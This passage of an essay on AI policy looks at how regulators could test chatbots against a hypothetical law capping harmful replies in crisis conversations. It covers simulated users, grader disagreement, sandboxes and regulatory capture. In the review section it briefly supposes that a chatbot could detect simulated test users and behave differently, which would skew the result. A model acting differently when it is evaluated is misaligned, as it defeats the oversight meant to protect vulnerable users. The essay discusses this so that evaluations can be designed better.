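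The law also refers to replies, while the evaluators counted conversations. If each conversation contained ten replies and each failed conversation contained one harmful reply, the rate would be 12 in 20,000, or 0.06%. The developer would probably prefer that figure, so the regulator should specify the unit before anyone knows which choice would help the company.

### Which conversations and whose judgement

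The result also depends on what the simulated users say. In *SAFE-Teen*, Mock, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran 32,555 simulated conversations between teenagers and 18 chatbots and scored them on 22 safety criteria developed with clinicians. They created several versions of each scenario, varying how the teenager behaved after a certain point. When the teenager pushed back after a chatbot set a limit, failure rates on diagnosis, medication and substance misuse rose by 10 to 12 percentage points.

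Suppose the chatbot in the example fails in 0.2% of conversations with users who accept its limits and in 2% of those with users who push back. If 10% of the test users push back, the overall failure rate is 0.38%. If half do, it is 1.1%, which is over the limit on either reading of the law. Estimating what share of real users push back is a technical matter, and evaluators could do it from the developer's records. A regulator might still want the test to include a larger share of these users than in real use, because they may be in greater danger, but that would be a choice about whom the law should protect most.

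The access that the developer gives evaluators can also change the result. Mock and colleagues ran every conversation with and without hidden instructions telling the chatbot that the user was a teenager and that it should focus on safety. The overall failure rate was 24.9% with the instructions and 43.3% without them. A regulator should therefore require access to the version of the chatbot that the public will use. If the test version has stricter instructions than the public one, evaluators learn little about the product from its score.

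Someone then has to judge the replies. Bentley and colleagues had three clinicians rate each of 90 simulated conversations on five aspects of safety, such as whether the chatbot noticed the risk. The clinicians had trained with the same scoring guide, but all three agreed on only 75% of the ratings and split two to one on nearly all the others. In the invented test, suppose all three clinicians fail seven conversations, two fail another five, and one fails another 15.

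| A conversation fails if | Failures in 2,000 | Observed rate | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three clinicians fail it | 7 | 0.35% | 0.72% |
| At least two fail it | 12 | 0.60% | 1.05% |
| At least one fails it | 27 | 1.35% | 1.96% |

Under either reading of the law, the chatbot passes if all three clinicians must agree and fails if one is enough. Some disagreements may be mistakes that better training would remove. Others may reflect different views of good care, in which case the voting rule determines whose view counts.

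AI systems can grade more cheaply, but they do not avoid this problem. The AI judge that Bentley and colleagues tested agreed with the clinicians' majority view about as well as the clinicians agreed with one another. The *VERA-MH Concept Paper* (2025) reports that an earlier version was much more lenient, rating 88% of chatbot behaviour as best practice, compared with 46% for the clinicians. A regulator that accepts an AI judge should name the version and check it against human ratings. Most of these researchers work for Spring Health, a mental health company that also employs the clinicians, so an outside check would be useful.

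The word "encourage" leaves out another harm. In the study by Mock and colleagues, the safety instructions cut failures involving emotional dependence from 54% to 15%, but chatbots still failed to respond properly to indirect signs of suicide risk 52% of the time. A chatbot that misses a veiled mention of suicide has not encouraged anything, so it could comply with the invented law. Evaluators can point out this gap, but legislators should decide whether to close it, because a duty to notice danger demands much more of a company than a duty not to make it worse.

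Officials cannot observe thousands of grading decisions, so evaluators can show them how the verdict changes under each reasonable choice of users, graders and voting rule, and give them a sample of the replies on which the clinicians disagreed. The regulator can then make the choices that affect the verdict and publish its reasons. People who have lived through such crises should also have a say, as they did when Spring Health invited comments on its scoring guide.

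### Organisations that answer to both sides

This exchange needs people whom both scientists and officials trust. Guston, Clark and colleagues (2000), in *Report of the Workshop on Boundary Organizations in Environmental Policy and Science*, describe "boundary organisations", which work between science and politics. Guston sets three criteria for them. A boundary organisation must help people create things that both sides can use for their own purposes, such as a computer model or a standard research agreement. It must involve scientists, policymakers and often professional mediators. It must also answer separately to each side, so neither can simply take it over.

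In American farming, county educators fill this role between farmers and university scientists. They turn general research into local advice and tell researchers what farmers need to know. The university employs the educators, but an elected local committee helps set their priorities and can recommend hiring or firing them. Educators therefore have a reason to heed both the science and the farmers.

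The Health Effects Institute is closer to AI evaluation because it studies the products of a powerful industry. It grew out of disputes in the late 1970s between US carmakers and the Environmental Protection Agency over the science behind pollution rules. Each side paid half of the institute's budget, about $3 million. The sponsors approved appointments to the board, which then acted independently. One committee chose and oversaw the research, and another reviewed the results and published its critique alongside them. For AI, one group could build the crisis test and another could look for faults in it, and both would send their reports to the regulator.

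Charles Powers, one of the report's authors, helped found the institute, but outsiders have also reviewed the institute's work. In 1993 the National Academy of Sciences found that its research was good but lacked relevance and timeliness. Delays would matter even more in AI, where a two-year study could describe a product that nobody uses any more. A good reputation doesn't guarantee survival either. Congress's Office of Technology Assessment won respect for its neutrality by answering to both Republicans and Democrats, but Congress abolished the office in 1995, mainly to show that it was cutting spending. The workshop aimed to find out whether such organisations existed, not whether they led to better rules.

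### Planning the decision before the test

Evaluators can also make their work more useful without a new institution. In *Policy-Oriented AI Evaluations*, a talk about the research organisation RAND's work, Wei advises them to start with a capability that policymakers care about and can act on. They should then choose a method they can afford. Multiple-choice questions are the cheapest and least realistic, followed by open-ended questions, long tasks with many steps, and finally trials with human volunteers. Last, they should connect the result to an estimate of real-world risk and to possible actions, because a busy official can learn very little from a score alone.

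For the chatbot law, the regulator and evaluators could agree on the following plan before running the 2,000 conversations.

| Failures | What the result means | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 11 | The whole interval is below 1% | The developer may release the chatbot |
| 12 to 28 | The interval includes 1% | The developer pays for another 2,000 conversations |
| 29 or more | The whole interval is above 1% | The developer must fix the chatbot before release |

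The chatbot with 12 failures would go to a second round. If it had another 12 failures there, the total would be 24 in 4,000, the upper bound would fall to 0.89%, and the developer could release it. The plan should allow only one extra round and count all 4,000 conversations, because a developer that could keep testing would eventually get a good result by luck. The evaluators should send the full results to the regulator and the developer at the same time, and the regulator should have a deadline for its decision, so that nobody can withhold a bad result or put off acting on it.

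If evaluators follow Wei's advice and concentrate on what already interests policymakers, they may neglect harms that nobody in government has noticed. Wei accepts that the capabilities evaluators choose this way may not be the most worrying ones in isolation. A public institute could reserve part of its budget for open exploration, through which someone might discover, before any legislator asks, that chatbots miss indirect signs of suicide risk.

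Officials and evaluators can also draft the rule together, as the two students did in the experiment by Nahar and colleagues. For the chatbot law, a lawyer could define "encourage", and evaluators could separately apply the definition to 20 difficult replies. If they disagreed about six, the lawyer would rewrite the definition and the evaluators would test it on 20 new replies. This takes a few days and can reveal vagueness before a company has any money at stake.

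Secondments, in which one organisation lends staff to another for a fixed period, can pass on knowledge that rarely appears in documents. An evaluator who spent six months at a regulator would learn how officials must justify a decision in court, while an official at a testing institute would learn how easily a small change of wording can alter a score. For *Going pro?*, Groves, Winecoff and Bogen (2025) interviewed 15 people with experience of checking AI systems or of related training and standards work. The interviewees broadly agreed that such work requires technical knowledge, legal fluency and experience of risk management, but disagreed about how much of each. Since few people have all three, lending staff may be quicker than hiring someone who does. A regulator should be more careful about borrowing staff from a developer, and should at least keep them away from any case involving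 their employer.

### What Europe's sandboxes have found

A regulatory sandbox is a more formal kind of cooperation, in which a company develops or tests a product for a limited time under a regulator's supervision, following an agreed plan. Britain's financial regulator started the first one in 2016, and the EU's AI Act requires every member state to set up or join one for AI. Companies that follow the authority's guidance in good faith do not face administrative fines for breaches during the test, but they remain liable if they harm someone. National authorities must report what they learn to the AI Office each year. In May 2026, EU negotiators agreed to move the deadline for opening the sandboxes from August 2026 to August 2027. At the time, only one of the 27 countries had one running, according to The Regulatory Review's *Will AI Regulatory Sandboxes Work?* (2026).

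Spain started its sandbox early. Marcelin (2026) reports in *AI regulatory sandboxes* that it took in 12 high-risk systems in 2025, and that the experience helped the Spanish authority publish compliance guidelines that December. Companies could use these guidelines while Europe's technical standards were still unfinished.

Norway, which is outside the EU but applies its data protection law, the GDPR, has a longer record. In *From watchdogs to partners in tech innovation*, Paul and Åm (2025) studied the AI sandbox of Norway's data protection authority. The sandbox ran 16 projects up to December 2024, most of them with public bodies, and each lasted three to six months. The authority normally assigned each project a half-time project manager and two other specialists, such as a lawyer and a technologist. Officials said that companies knew the general rules but asked how they worked in practice,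 and that the authority often did not know either.

A university gave 15 staff members an AI assistant that could read their documents and email. The trial showed that if a student wrote to ask for help with an exam because of an illness, the assistant would receive the student's health data. The university decided against using the system fully. A lawyer who had read only the product description might have missed this problem, and so might an engineer who did not know which data the law protects.

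Regulators' technical skills are a weak point. Landa-Oregi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues (2026), in *Designing a Boundary Negotiating Artifact for Collaborative Socio-Technical Sense-Making*, report that the authorities responsible for AI sandboxes have limited or no technical expertise in assessing AI, depending on the country. A panel described in FARI's *Elevating AI oversight* concluded that regulators need enough technical knowledge to answer companies' "nitty-gritty" questions.

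Landa-Oregi and colleagues think the main difficulty is a lack of shared understanding, not of information. Companies struggle to turn legal duties into engineering tasks, and officials struggle to interpret scores. 99% accuracy in detecting objects may be fine for a security camera but unacceptable for a self-driving car looking for pedestrians. The team built software with a catalogue of tests, a shared display of the results and an automatic report. Only technical users understood the first design, so they added simple checklists and a description of the system's purpose. They collected informal feedback, mostly at conferences, but have not yet tried the software in a working sandbox, so its effect on regulators' decisions is unknown.

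A sandbox need not include measurement. *The Bathtub of European AI Governance* (Deckenbrunnen, Buscemi and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes regulatory sandboxes from technical ones, in which evaluators measure properties such as accuracy, robustness and bias. Norway's projects dealt mainly with legal questions. A sandbox for the chatbot law would need both kinds of work, because officials would have to define a harmful reply and evaluators would have to count the replies that fit the definition.

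There is little evidence that sandboxes produce better rules or safer products. *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act* (2025) notes a "dearth of empirical research" on their effectiveness. The best-known result is that companies in Britain's financial sandbox raised more money than similar companies outside it. This may mean that investors valued the regulator's attention, but it does not show that customers were safer.

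### Cooperation without capture

Officials who spend months helping a company solve its problems may start to see the law as one of those problems. Paul and Åm found signs of this in Norway. The welfare agency wanted to use people's data to build a tool for managing sick leave, and the authority concluded that the agency lacked a sufficient legal basis under the privacy protections that the authority exists to enforce. An official told the researchers that when staff met legal barriers to innovation, they would raise the issue, for example by pressing the ministry to change the law.

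The same case is also evidence against the fear of capture, since the authority told a large and influential agency that its plan lacked a legal basis. It reached a similar view about a police tool for detecting child abuse in chatrooms. But Paul and Åm interviewed only three officials, all from the authority, and had no similar regulator without a sandbox to compare it with. Their study cannot show whether cooperation made the authority more lenient overall. A private developer with a product to sell might also push the authority harder than a public body would.

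Sandboxes have drawbacks besides capture. The authority had 68 staff in 2023 and received more than 4,200 new cases, and officials said that sandbox work took time from enforcement. They also seldom checked what participants did after a project ended.

Norway uses several safeguards. Participants get no exemption from the law, and the authority's advice is not binding, so it can still take action against them later. The authority publishes a detailed report on each project, so outsiders can criticise its reasoning and other companies get the same guidance. It also rejects projects that are clearly illegal, offer little public value or fall outside its powers. But it does not fully disclose how it applies these limits, and Paul and Åm want more open debate about such choices.

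Marcelin raises the risk that a company in the EU might look for the most lenient national sandbox. Common rules on entry, testing and reports would make this harder. Regulators could also have some officials advise a company and others decide whether to punish it, much as the Health Effects Institute separates the people who oversee research from those who review it. A small authority that lacks the staff for this could instead ask an authority in another country to review a sample of its decisions.

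Von Knebel points out that avoiding cooperation could leave officials even more dependent on companies. For the chatbot law, the regulator could let the developer explain its system and comment on the test, but not choose the conversations, the graders or the pass mark. If the regulator published the developer's comments and its own replies, outsiders could see which side had persuaded the other.

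### When the rule comes up for review

The regulator should give the crisis test an expiry date, perhaps a year after it takes effect, and begin the review several months earlier. Evaluators would compare the test results with a sample of real conversations, with identifying details removed. Suppose the test found a failure rate of 0.6%, but 1.4% of the real conversations fail. If real users push back more often than the simulated ones did, the regulator can change the mix of simulated users. If the chatbot seems to detect which users are simulated, evaluators need to make them more realistic.

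Legislators should decide whether to change the 1% limit itself. If most chatbots now fail in only 0.1% of conversations, the old limit may be needlessly lax. If developers have met it by cutting off anyone who sounds unhappy, legislators may need to add a duty to offer help. They should avoid replacing the limit with a requirement to be no worse than rival products, because that standard would loosen if every product got worse. If the average failure rate rose to 2%, for example, a chatbot that failed in 1.5% of conversations would comply, even though it would break the original limit.
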